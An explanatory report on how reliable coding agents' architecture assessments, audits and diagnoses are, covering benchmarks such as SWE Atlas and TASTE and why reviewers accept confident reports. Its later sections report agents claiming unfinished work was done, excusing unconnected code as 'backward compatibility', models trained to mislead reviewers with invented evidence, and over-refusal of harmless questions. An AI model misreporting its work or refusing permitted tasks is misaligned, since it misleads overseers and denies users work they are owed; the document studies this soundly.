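# How reliable are AI coding agents' high-level assessments, and how reviewers check them

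## What high-level assessments are and why tests do not settle them

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by itself, reading and editing files, running commands and reporting back to the person who set the task. Many of its tasks have a result that a program can check, such as whether a bug fix removed the bug. Developers also ask agents for high-level assessments, which are written judgements about a whole system, such as an explanation of how it works, an assessment of its architecture, an audit, a diagnosis of a failure or advice on what to redesign. These are often long, fluent documents, and the reader has to decide how much of them to believe.

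Developers often ask coding agents questions that can call for a high-level assessment. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, and used a language model to sort the developers' prompts by purpose. The most common specific purpose was understanding existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for creating new code. This is only a rough guide to the demand for high-level assessments, because many of those prompts were probably narrow questions and the developers had all volunteered for public logging. But some requests are broad. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions in code editors, includes a developer's request that an AI "check whether the implementation is consistent with the requirements and design documents". Anthropic's *Common workflows*,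 a help page for its agent Claude Code, suggests the prompt "explain the main architecture patterns used here".

### How a coding agent works

A software project is usually kept in a repository, which is roughly a folder containing the project's files and the history of every change to them. A commit is a saved change to one or more files, with a short message describing it. Developers usually make commits on a branch, a parallel version of the project, and then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into the main version. Colleagues can comment on the proposal, approve it or ask for changes. (These definitions paraphrase the glossary of GitHub, a site that hosts repositories.) Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with what is expected. For example, a test might place an order for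 two items and check the total. Teams often run the whole suite automatically after each commit, a practice called continuous integration.

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. It estimates that between 22% and 29% of the 128,018 GitHub projects sampled had adopted one by February 2026. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends it the task and a list of tools, then reads the reply. If the reply requests a tool, say to open a file or run the tests, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a minimal agent to document this design, and its central loop takes 18 lines of code.

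The loop stops when the model requests no more tools and writes a message to the user instead. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's agent Codex, Bolin (2026) explains that every turn ends with such a message and that the work is then complete from the agent's perspective. The model's output determines when the loop stops, so the software may be in any condition when the message appears.

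A coding agent leaves two documents when it finishes a task. The execution record is the log of everything the agent read, ran and received back. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, for example, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the developer's machine. The work report is the agent's account of what it did and found, written for a human reader. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so the report often becomes their main source on what has changed. Both documents are distinct from the system state, which is what is true of the code, its configuration, its data and the running software at a given moment.

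In a case from the same study, an agent made the edit it described but was wrong about its effect. A user reported that a program was failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to create the tables and wrote that this ensured they would exist before anything tried to query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again at its own routine only when challenged, and the routine turned out to discard every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. Anyone reading the record would have found the edit, but the tables still did not exist.

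How much an agent checks its work also depends on the request. Anthropic's description divides an agent's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Its six-step example for the request "fix the failing tests" starts and ends with running the test suite, but a question about the codebase "might only need context gathering". An assessment can therefore reach its reader without the verification step that would have exposed a mistake in a bug fix.

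### What a test can mark and what it cannot

Suppose a shop charges for delivery twice whenever it splits an order into two parcels. A developer writes a test that places a split order and checks for a single delivery charge. The test fails on the old code. The repair meets its criterion if this test passes on the repaired code and all the tests that passed before still pass.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare models, work in the same way. *StatePortal* (2026), a paper on testing interactive software, describes two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails before the fix and passes after it, so it checks what the fix was supposed to change. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after, and guards against a patch that repairs one thing but breaks another. Running a test on both versions of the code determines its label, so nobody has to judge the patch.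 *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which builds its benchmark from real bug reports, excludes any task without at least one fail-to-pass test, because no test would then show that the fix had worked. A task whose result a program can mark right or wrong is called a verifiable task.

Test results can be misleading even for bug fixes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches which pass all of the developers' own tests can still be incorrect. *StatePortal* studies repairs for which no fail-to-pass test existed. The defects were visible on screen, like a game character walking through a wall, but the program and its tests ran without failing. A passing test suite is evidence about little beyond the situations its tests create. Still, people who disagree about a bug fix can usually resolve the disagreement by writing the missing test and running it.

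It is much less clear what one would run to check an architecture assessment. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *RepoProbe* that when the task changes from making tests pass to explaining how a repository works, "there is no single executable signal", and correctness depends on many facts in different places. Their benchmark has 500 questions from real developer discussions, about repositories that average roughly 1,200 files and 380,000 lines of code. To mark an answer, they had to break the reference answer into one to four weighted points and look for each point separately.

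*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) grades answers with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written in advance. The average question has about ten criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. One question is why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding application, sometimes sends incoming replies to the wrong user. A full answer needs three observations from the running program.

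- The database allows two contacts to share one reply address, and the lookup returns whichever matching contact comes first.
- Several replies to the same address reach different contacts, and eventually a different user.
- At least one reply matches no contact, and the answer describes what happens to it.

An engineer could get the first point largely by reading code and write a persuasive explanation around it, with the other two missing. Each point is a matter of fact. What no program supplied was the list itself: an expert had to decide which facts a good answer must contain. In everyday work nobody has written that list, and the reader of an assessment is left to notice what is absent. (Agents do often leave required facts out, on the benchmark evidence so far.)

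Some parts of an assessment are not matters of fact in this sense. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Using LLMs in Software Design* that design outcomes are harder to specify and evaluate than code, and often depend on the particular project. A test suite can show that a program still behaves as before after a reorganisation, but not whether the new structure will be easier to maintain, because that depends on future changes and the people who make them.

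### Five kinds of claim

A claim is one statement in a report that someone could check separately. A long assessment may contain dozens of claims that need different kinds of evidence to check, and its even tone tends to hide these differences. It helps to sort the claims by what would prove them wrong.

Some claims are about what the agent did, such as running the tests or reading every module, and the evidence for them is the execution record. The claim is false if the record contains no such command, a command that covered only part of the suite, or output that lists failures. In their study of work reports, Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records do, and count both as unfaithful. The second kind may be true, but the agent's work gives no reason to think so. Faithfulness is distinct from success, since an agent can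 report an unfinished job accurately or misdescribe a job that went well.

Claims about how the system behaves, or why it fails, have to be checked against runtime evidence, meaning observations from running the software. Reading the code can make such claims plausible but doesn't settle them. A single contrary run is enough to refute a claim that the system "always" or "never" does something. A claim about a cause is doubtful if the failure also occurs where the supposed cause is absent. If the failure persists after someone removes the supposed cause, the diagnosis is at best incomplete (there may have been two causes).

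To judge whether a system's structure follows the intended design, a reviewer needs a statement of that design as well as the code. The two often diverge over the years, a process known as architectural erosion. If a clear rule states which parts of the system may depend on which, one forbidden dependency refutes the claim that every part complies. Otherwise, two competent engineers can disagree about whether the same line of code breaks anything, and studying the code further will not resolve their disagreement.

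An audit contains two claims: that the problems it lists are real, and that there are no others. A listed problem is not real if the fault cannot occur, perhaps because earlier code already rejects the bad input. The audit's precision is the share of listed problems that are real. Its recall is the share of real problems that it lists, which is far harder to know because the missed problems are not in the document. A single unlisted defect disproves the second claim, but no list of findings, however long, can prove it.

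Recommendations are hard to test because no observation alone can refute a claim about what a team should do. But they usually rest on premises about the present ("this module changes more often than the others"), predictions ("the team will release faster"), and priorities that are for the system's owners to decide. A recommendation can lose its justification if a premise is false or if another option meets the same need with less work. Waiting to see whether the prediction comes true is risky, because architectural decisions are hard to reverse once a system has grown.

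### An invented report

The following shop, its software and the agent's report are all invented. An online shop runs its orders through a system of 12 modules. The team's design document arranges them in three layers:

| Layer | Modules |
|---|---|
| Interface | storefront, admin panel |
| Business rules | cart, pricing, checkout, orders, payments, shipping, returns, notifications |
| Data access | order store, catalogue store |

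A module may call only modules in its own layer or the layer directly below. When a payment succeeds, the notifications module emails the customer an order confirmation.

The head of the team asks a coding agent to run the tests, explain what happens when a confirmation fails to send, assess the architecture, audit the handling of input and recommend what to change. The agent returns a report of many pages, with diagrams, file names and section headings, and without a word of doubt. Its summary contains five sentences:

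- **A.** "I ran the full test suite, and all 412 tests pass."
- **B.** "The system retries failed order confirmations, and duplicates cannot occur."
- **C.** "Every module respects the intended layering."
- **D.** "The audit found 12 input-handling defects, and no others remain."
- **E.** "Payments should become a separate service."

An input-handling defect is a place where the system accepts outside data without checking it properly, such as an order for minus three shirts. A separate service would be its own program, which the team could deploy independently and the other modules would reach over a network. There are 12 defects and 12 modules by coincidence.

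The sentences follow the order of the five kinds, but most of them contain more than one claim. In A, the agent claims that it ran the tests, that the run covered the full suite and that every test passed. In B, it describes a mechanism, which one observed retry would partly confirm. It also claims that something "cannot" happen, which covers every crash and delay that might ever interrupt a confirmation. C makes a claim about each of 12 modules. D contains 12 findings and a statement about everything the audit did not find.

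A is also the easiest to reproduce, and a reader who does so may feel inclined to trust the rest. But even if A is true, it leaves B open unless some test interrupts a confirmation midway. It leaves C open too, because a program with badly tangled layers can pass every behavioural test its authors wrote. It has almost no bearing on E. If the 12 defects in D are real, then all 412 tests pass in a system with at least 12 faults, so their passing gives little reason to believe there are no others.

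## Does skill on tested coding tasks carry over to judgement?

Skill on tested coding tasks carries over only partly to judgement. Models that lead on bug fixing have usually led on open-ended software work too, so the two skills are related. But in studies that measured the same models on both, the agents satisfied experts far less often than they passed tests. This gap is shrinking on questions about code. The best agents fully answered about 40% of one demanding set of questions in spring 2026, and newer ones answer about 60%. There is less evidence of progress on judgements with nothing to measure, such as which of two research proposals is better.

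### One piece of work, two marks

SWE Atlas, the benchmark that includes the SimpleLogin question, allows the most direct comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues had professional engineers write 284 tasks for 18 open-source projects. The agent answers questions about a codebase in 124 tasks, writes tests in 90, and refactors code (reorganises it without changing what the program does) in 70.

A refactoring passes only if it satisfies the tests and every mandatory criterion in a rubric. A program runs the project's tests, and any new tests that come with the task, before and after the agent's change. The change fails if it breaks a relevant test or if the agent edited the test files. An AI model then marks the change against the rubric, which has about 17 criteria, such as whether the agent removed the code it was replacing.

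Each model passed the tests on 60% to 80% of the refactorings, but met all the mandatory criteria roughly 15 to 40 percentage points less often. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 met both standards on 39% of refactorings in a minimal harness and 49% in Claude Code.

A change can pass one standard and fail the other. Suppose an agent at the invented shop moves the calculation of delivery charges from checkout to shipping, but leaves the old copy in checkout. All 412 tests pass, because customers still pay the right amount. But the shop now has the same rule in two places, and the next developer to change the price of delivery may change only one of them. The agents in SWE Atlas often left structural work half done in this way. A test for unchanged behaviour is a weak test of a refactoring, because an agent can pass it by changing very little.

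The gap was smaller for test writing, at 10 to 15 points, perhaps because the automatic check is more demanding. The graders replace the function under test with a stub that does nothing, and the agent's tests have to fail on the stub. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming email. It chose a case in which all the messages had already been read, then checked that the function returned zero, made no calls and left two messages in the mailbox. A stub that does nothing would pass all of these checks. The reference solution used cases where the function has to do something, such as delete messages so that the mailbox shrinks from three to one.

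Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that agents wrote many tests with weak checks and seldom tested what a function should leave unchanged. This matters for sentence A of the invented report. If an agent wrote some of the shop's 412 tests, passing those tests may be poor evidence even about the behaviour they are supposed to cover.

### Questions about a codebase

The codebase questions are closer to a high-level assessment. They cover how a system's parts fit together, why it behaves strangely or what protects it from attack, and the agent usually has to run the software to answer. In the May 2026 paper, GPT-5.4 fully answered 40.8% of them and Opus 4.7 fully answered 40.3%, each in its own company's harness. Models with reported scores over 80% on SWE-bench, the best-known collection of bug-fixing tasks, scored at most about 35% on an early version of the Raghavendra and colleagues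 leaderboard.

One missed criterion fails the whole answer, so an agent that met each of ten criteria 91% of the time, independently, would pass only 39% of the questions. An answer can fail even if every sentence in it is true, because it leaves out one required point, so a score of 40% does not mean that most of what the agent wrote was false. The refactoring tests are also all-or-nothing, with an average of 18 per task, so strict marking alone is unlikely to explain the gap there.

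Unreliable marking doesn't look like a large part of it either. The marker, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, agreed closely with human markers on a sample of 200 criteria (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). When Raghavendra and colleagues had it mark the same answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria. However, human experts chose the criteria, and other experts might have chosen different ones.

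Agents were also inconsistent. Across all three kinds of task, GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of the time on average, but it passed only 29.2% of tasks in all three attempts. For Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Claude model, the figures were 31.6% and 14.4%. These drops are large, but they would be larger if the results were pure luck. If every task had the same 43.5% chance of success on each attempt, GPT-5.4 would have passed only about 8% of them all three times. It seems to pass some tasks reliably, fail others almost every time, and vary from run to run on the rest. A reader of a single report cannot tell which group their question belongs to.

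Raghavendra and colleagues used a language model to sort the criteria the leading agents failed to meet. For Claude models, the most common problem, at 46% of failures, was a lack of runtime evidence. The agent explained what the code appeared to do, although the question was explicitly about what happens when it runs. GPT models ran experiments but tended to leave part of the question unanswered.

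The attempts on the SimpleLogin question show the difference. GPT-5.4 started a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four replies and recorded where each one went. It lost the mark because it never sent a reply that matched no contact. Sonnet 4.6 identified the cause in the code but sent only one reply, which couldn't show that the same address led to different people. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code. An agent could also have written Sentence B of the invented report, about retries and duplicates, without running anything.

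### Patches that maintainers turned down

A rubric reflects what its writers thought important, but a project's maintainers decide which changes to accept and have to look after the code afterwards. Four maintainers of three widely used Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents from 2024 and 2025 had produced for SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 bug-fixing tasks. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

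The reviewers also assessed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Experienced reviewers evidently disagree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions, about much usable work. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. Even after this correction, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the agents' test pass rate. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

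Some patches were rejected only for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after reading the maintainer's comments, so the result does not measure what agents can achieve with feedback. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is several generations behind today's models. Weak evidence suggested that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but it largely disappeared when the researchers counted only the models that had been the best of their time.

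### Judging proposals

When an agent recommends turning payments into a separate service, as in sentence E, it has to judge whether the project would go better with the change than without it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a comparable judgement about AI safety research in *TASTE*. They gave models pairs of research proposals and checked how often the models preferred the same one as experienced researchers.

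Most of the work went into finding pairs of proposals with a defensible answer. An AI model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores. Researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, and 68% of the time afterwards on judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time.

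Guessing would score 50%, and the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. Opus 5 scored near chance, although it leads the SWE Atlas leaderboard for codebase questions. A model can therefore be unusually good at explaining how software works and still do no better than guessing at this kind of choice. The margins of error are about ten points either way, too wide to rank the models, and almost all the scores were within the range that guessing might produce.

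There are reasons not to make too much of the low scores. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. It did worse when both addressed the same question, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in those cases models pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent around ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had reasoned in very little text and could not search the web, so both sets of judgements may have been hasty.

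Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is "a growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They focus on whether AI can take over AI research. They write that most evaluations of this use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that models have improved rapidly on those tasks. In the first results from their own open-ended evaluations, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by leading agents. These results are good evidence that a gap exists, but they don't settle whether it is growing. That will be clearer when they repeat the evaluations with newer models, as they plan to do.

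The newest models have also fallen short on ordinary professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. A pass-or-fail result like this doesn't show how quickly the models are approaching that standard.

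### The case that the gap is closing

The strongest evidence is the current SWE Atlas leaderboard. These are the shares of codebase questions that successive OpenAI and Anthropic models answered in full, each in its maker's harness and with a margin of error of about five points:

| Anthropic model | Score | OpenAI model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | GPT-5.3 | 32.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.3% | GPT-5.4 | 40.8% |
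| Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | GPT-5.5 | 45.4% |
| Opus 5 | 63.2% | GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% |

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 60.0%. Scores were already improving before the period the table covers. On a sample of 30 tasks from each workflow, Raghavendra and colleagues found that every release from Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026 beat the one before it at questions, test writing and refactoring. Scores on ordinary bug fixing were already above 80% and had much less room to rise, so the gap was almost certain to narrow somewhat.

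Some models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, refused unusually many harmless questions because the questions triggered their security filters. The leaderboard counts a refusal as a failure, so the rise from 39.0% for Fable 5 to 60.0% for Fable 5.1 may partly reflect fewer refusals. Raghavendra and colleagues also doubled the number of steps newer models may take in the minimal harness, so old and new scores there are harder to compare. The tasks are also public, and the paper warns that future models may become fitted to its rubrics and projects without becoming better engineers to the same degree.

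Even so, a rise this large is hard to dismiss. A reviewer who learned in early 2026 that agents usually fail such questions should update that view, at least for the best models. Around four in ten answers still lack something an expert considered essential.

A model has also overtaken experts at one form of judgement, choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research and development. The model under test only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed second model wrote the code, to keep coding skill out of the comparison. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the benchmark.

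Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat it and could reach the experts' score with less than half the computing time for experiments, a ratio of 2.3 with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. However, Sherburn found no such acceleration in the models' final scores.

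Models beat experts at choosing experiments but are close to guessing when they choose between research proposals. The tasks and models differ in many ways, so this comparison needs care, but access to feedback seems especially relevant. In *TasteVal* the model runs an experiment, sees the result and can correct a bad idea, and the work ends in a score. A model that compares two proposals gets no such feedback. Neither, usually, does an agent that assesses a system's architecture, because it can't measure now whether the design will suit the next five years. The outlook is better for diagnosis, because the agent can often check its explanation by running the system.

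### Four explanations

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. When the grader is a test suite, scoring is easy and fairly reliable, so a company can train on a very large number of tasks. Agents may therefore be better at the kinds of work they have practised with clear scores. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues from incentives, rather than from an experiment, that AI companies concentrate on tasks with a numeric, easily verified result, and that people have to create such measures for other work if they want models to improve at it.

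Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, also blame a missing training signal, but a different one. They propose that AI ability is uneven because some mental functions shape people's behaviour yet are hard to infer from it. Their examples include metacognition (knowing the limits of one's own knowledge) and abductive reasoning (finding the most likely explanation for incomplete evidence). An engineer needs both to diagnose a fault. If they are right, better grading may not be enough, because the training data would also lack information about these functions. They suggest that neuroscience could supply it, but the large datasets this would require do not exist yet.

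Developers may in fact reward open-ended work, but reward the wrong thing. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes months of work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the agents often skipped the difficult parts, said they had finished, and played down or left out the problems.

In one case, Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but never connected them, so the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the agent described the leftover code as a deliberate choice for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had converted the program, it acknowledged that it had not.

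He suspects the graders are the cause. If a grader cannot easily tell good work from work that looks good, training will reward both, and an agent may learn to avoid the parts where failure would be obvious. He also speculates that Anthropic trained these models on relatively more tasks of this kind, which would have made them more capable at loosely specified work but also more misleading about it. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less competent at such tasks.

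These observations come from one expert user, without a controlled comparison. Greenblatt says that he gives agents unusually hard tasks and lets them run alone for a long time, and that people who work closely with an agent on typical software tasks should see far fewer of these failures. He also accepts that some of the failures may be honest mistakes. Readers who replied did little to test his explanation. One added similar cases, including agents that marked hacking challenges as complete without solving them. Another expected automated safety research to contain plenty of the same kind of cheating alongside real progress.

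Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear, on tasks as hard for future models as his were for these models. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. Many architecture assessments and design recommendations fit that description.

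Another possible explanation is that agents lack context. A maintainer may reject a patch because of a discussion two years ago that the agent has never seen. Missing context must matter a great deal for recommendations. The head of the invented shop's team may know that the company is about to change its payment provider, which could settle the question in sentence E. But missing context is a poor explanation for most failures on SWE Atlas. To answer the SimpleLogin question, an agent needed only the code and a running copy of the program. In the test-writing tasks, agents followed project-wide conventions but overlooked helper functions in the module they were working on, which they could have found by reading nearby files.

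Finally, the open-ended tasks may be harder. The expected changes in the SWE Atlas refactorings involve over 30 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Verified. Success rates fell as the changes grew, then rose slightly for the very largest, many of which were mechanical renamings. Agents did best at moving code, with success rates of 57% to 67%. The best two completed only about half of the tasks that required breaking up a large, tangled piece of code. Difficulty clearly accounts for some of the gap, though the size of a change is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Difficulty explains less about refactorings that pass every test but fail the rubric, although finishing a job properly is arguably harder than leaving the program working.

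### How to tell them apart

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results. To test for difficulty, researchers could match tested and open-ended tasks by how long they take a skilled engineer. If agents did equally well on both, difficulty would explain nearly all of the gap. To test for missing context, researchers could give agents the design documents and past review comments, and let them ask the team questions. If missing context is the problem, this should greatly improve agents' recommendations but help much less with questions like the one about SimpleLogin.

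The effect of training is harder to isolate, because companies change many things between one model and the next. We cannot tell from the leaderboard whether Opus 5 improved through practice on tested tasks, through practice on open-ended ones, or because it is a more capable model. A better experiment would further train one copy of a model on tested coding tasks and another copy on open-ended tasks with expert rubrics, then have both write new assessments. If the copy trained on tested tasks improved nearly as much as the other, that would show that the skill carries over and that the shortage of graded open-ended work matters less than it seems.

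To test Greenblatt's explanation, such an experiment would also need some markers who see only the finished report and others who compare it with the code and the running system. If training raised the first group's scores much more than the second's, it would be teaching the model to write convincing reports. Greenblatt's impression is that the appearance of agents' work is already improving faster than its quality.

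An easier way to get evidence is to ask the agent directly whether it did everything in the instructions. Greenblatt found that it typically admitted at once that it had not. If an agent can name what it left out, it was able to notice the omission, which is evidence that difficulty and missing context don't fully explain the failure. The answers need careful interpretation, though, because he also found that agents sometimes take a request to look for problems as a hint that there must be one. In one case, an agent kept asking him where the problem was when there was none.

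## Why reviewers accept confident reports without checking

Reviewers accept confident reports largely because checking one takes far more work than reading it. Experiments have also found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer even when the answer is no more accurate, and that developers tend to focus on the parts an AI has already flagged. The evidence is weaker for three other proposed causes: automation bias (a general readiness to follow a machine), heavy workloads, and the absence of an author who can explain the work. Nearly all of these studies used code or short answers, so applying their findings to long assessments takes some inference.

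Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Reviewers who accept a correct report without checking it haven't made that mistake, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of a problem. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a tool whose users approved 82% of the coding plans that an agent drafted for them. That rate would be worrying if half of the plans were bad, but reasonable if nearly all of them were good.

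### Checking costs more than reading

The team lead at the invented shop could read the agent's report in half an hour. Checking sentence B, on retries and duplicates, would mean interrupting a running system at awkward moments, and checking sentence C would mean following the calls that 12 modules make to each other. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites an experiment in which people relied on an AI more when its output was harder to check. Felder and colleagues cite evidence that overreliance falls when engaging with the material takes less effort.

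An experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gives some idea of how much time checking takes. They asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, to review short programs containing planted faults. In some of the reviews, the developer started from comments that identified every planted fault and supposedly came from an AI. These reviews took about as long as unaided reviews, which Tufano and colleagues attribute to the work of interpreting each comment and checking it against the code.

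With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest time saving. But its longest program had 528 lines, while the repositories in the RepoProbe benchmark average about 380,000 lines. If checking a correct and complete list takes as long as reviewing a small program from scratch, a reviewer who wants an AI's report to save time may have to leave part of it unchecked.

People do use easy checks. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described one occasion when they used AI for programming. In 53% of the accounts, the researcher ran the generated code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. Running a program is quick, and a crash or a nonsensical chart is hard to miss. A written assessment has no equally easy check, because a false statement about the code's layering causes no visible failure.

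Distrusting AI doesn't make its work easier to check. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, surveyed over 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 *State of Code* report. 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it. The wording exaggerates the contrast, since a developer who mostly trusts AI-generated code and usually checks it would be counted among both those who don't fully trust it and those who don't always verify it. Still, if developers skipped checks mainly because of misplaced trust, this much distrust should lead to more checking. In the same survey, 38% said that AI-generated code took more effort to review than colleagues' code.

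### Long explanations raise confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with an AI's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The 122 people who saw the models' original explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The other 179 saw explanations rewritten in three lengths and with three levels of stated confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

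The choice of questions may account for some of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Participants who expected an AI's usual performance would have guessed too high. The effect of length is harder to explain this way, because it comes from comparing explanations of different lengths.

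Participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence. The wording of the invented report doesn't help its reader in this way, because the agent used the same tone for the test run, which it could have observed directly, as for the claim that duplicates "cannot occur".

Most participants had no expertise in the subjects of the questions, and the models were much weaker than today's. The head of the shop's team knows the system and would probably notice a claim that contradicted their experience. But if nobody on the team has opened the returns module for three years, anyone reading the section on returns is in much the same position as the participants.

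Felder et al. and O'Brien et al. both cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Felder et al. add that showing people an answer's sources can help them judge it.

Software reviewers also like a clear explanation. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals each looked at four real security flaws and chose between two patches for each. Besides valuing correctness, they favoured patches that made clear how they removed the flaw, kept the program's existing behaviour and looked easy to apply. Both patches in every pair had passed the relevant tests, so preferring the clearer one may have done no harm. Clarity is useful in code that someone will have to maintain, but it becomes a problem when a reader treats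 it as evidence that a claim is true.

Training can make reviewers more likely to accept wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's judgements of its answers. The training did not make the model better at its task, but people approved its wrong answers more often. On question answering, the model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and arguments with subtle errors.

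Training methods have changed since the 2024 experiment. Grading by tests removes the human who could be persuaded, but tests cannot grade an assessment. Greenblatt has more recently raised the same concern, suspecting that graders reward work that merely looks good. This concern applies to both human and model graders. The 2024 experiment is good evidence that training can have this effect, but it does not show how often current agents mislead their readers.

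### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Serafini and colleagues tested how far people would follow bad advice by altering a version of ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure way of scrambling data. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of how developers repair security flaws with AI, neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame the 76 participants' overreliance. One advantage of the design is that the researchers knew the advice was wrong. But some participants may not have known that MD5 was insecure, in which case they had no contrary evidence to ignore.

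Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI assistance makes code less secure. *Helpful or Harmful?* describes an experiment in which 47 people worked with or without an early OpenAI coding model. Those who had the model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their code as more secure. A second experiment, with 58 people, found only marginal differences on a single task. In a third, with 25 people, an assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. All three tested early tools that helped people write code, so they are only indirect evidence about how people read an agent's conclusions.

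Iannone and colleagues found signs of a bias in the other direction. After each choice, they told participants that one patch came from a human and the other from an AI, although AI models had written both, and let them change their minds. Most participants ignored the label, but those who switched tended to choose the supposedly human patch, and some participants admitted a prejudice against AI.

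This is hard to reconcile with a strong general preference for machines. But the participants could always choose another patch. A reviewer reading an agent's architecture assessment rarely has a human-written one to choose instead, so rejecting it often means redoing the work, which even a sceptical reviewer may not want to do.

O'Brien and colleagues also found no reliable connection between researchers' confidence in their evaluation of the AI's output and the checks they described. That confidence was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more. The researchers' accounts were short recollections of a single task, and the categories of checks did not distinguish a careful inspection from a quick glance, so the study could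 have missed a real connection.

### Attention follows the list

In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers reviewed a program from scratch, started from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), or started from the complete list of planted faults.

| Starting point | Problems reported per review, on average | Planted faults found in a typical review | Different lines with comments, all reviews together |
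|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 |
| Complete list of planted faults | 9.6 | 100% | 407 |

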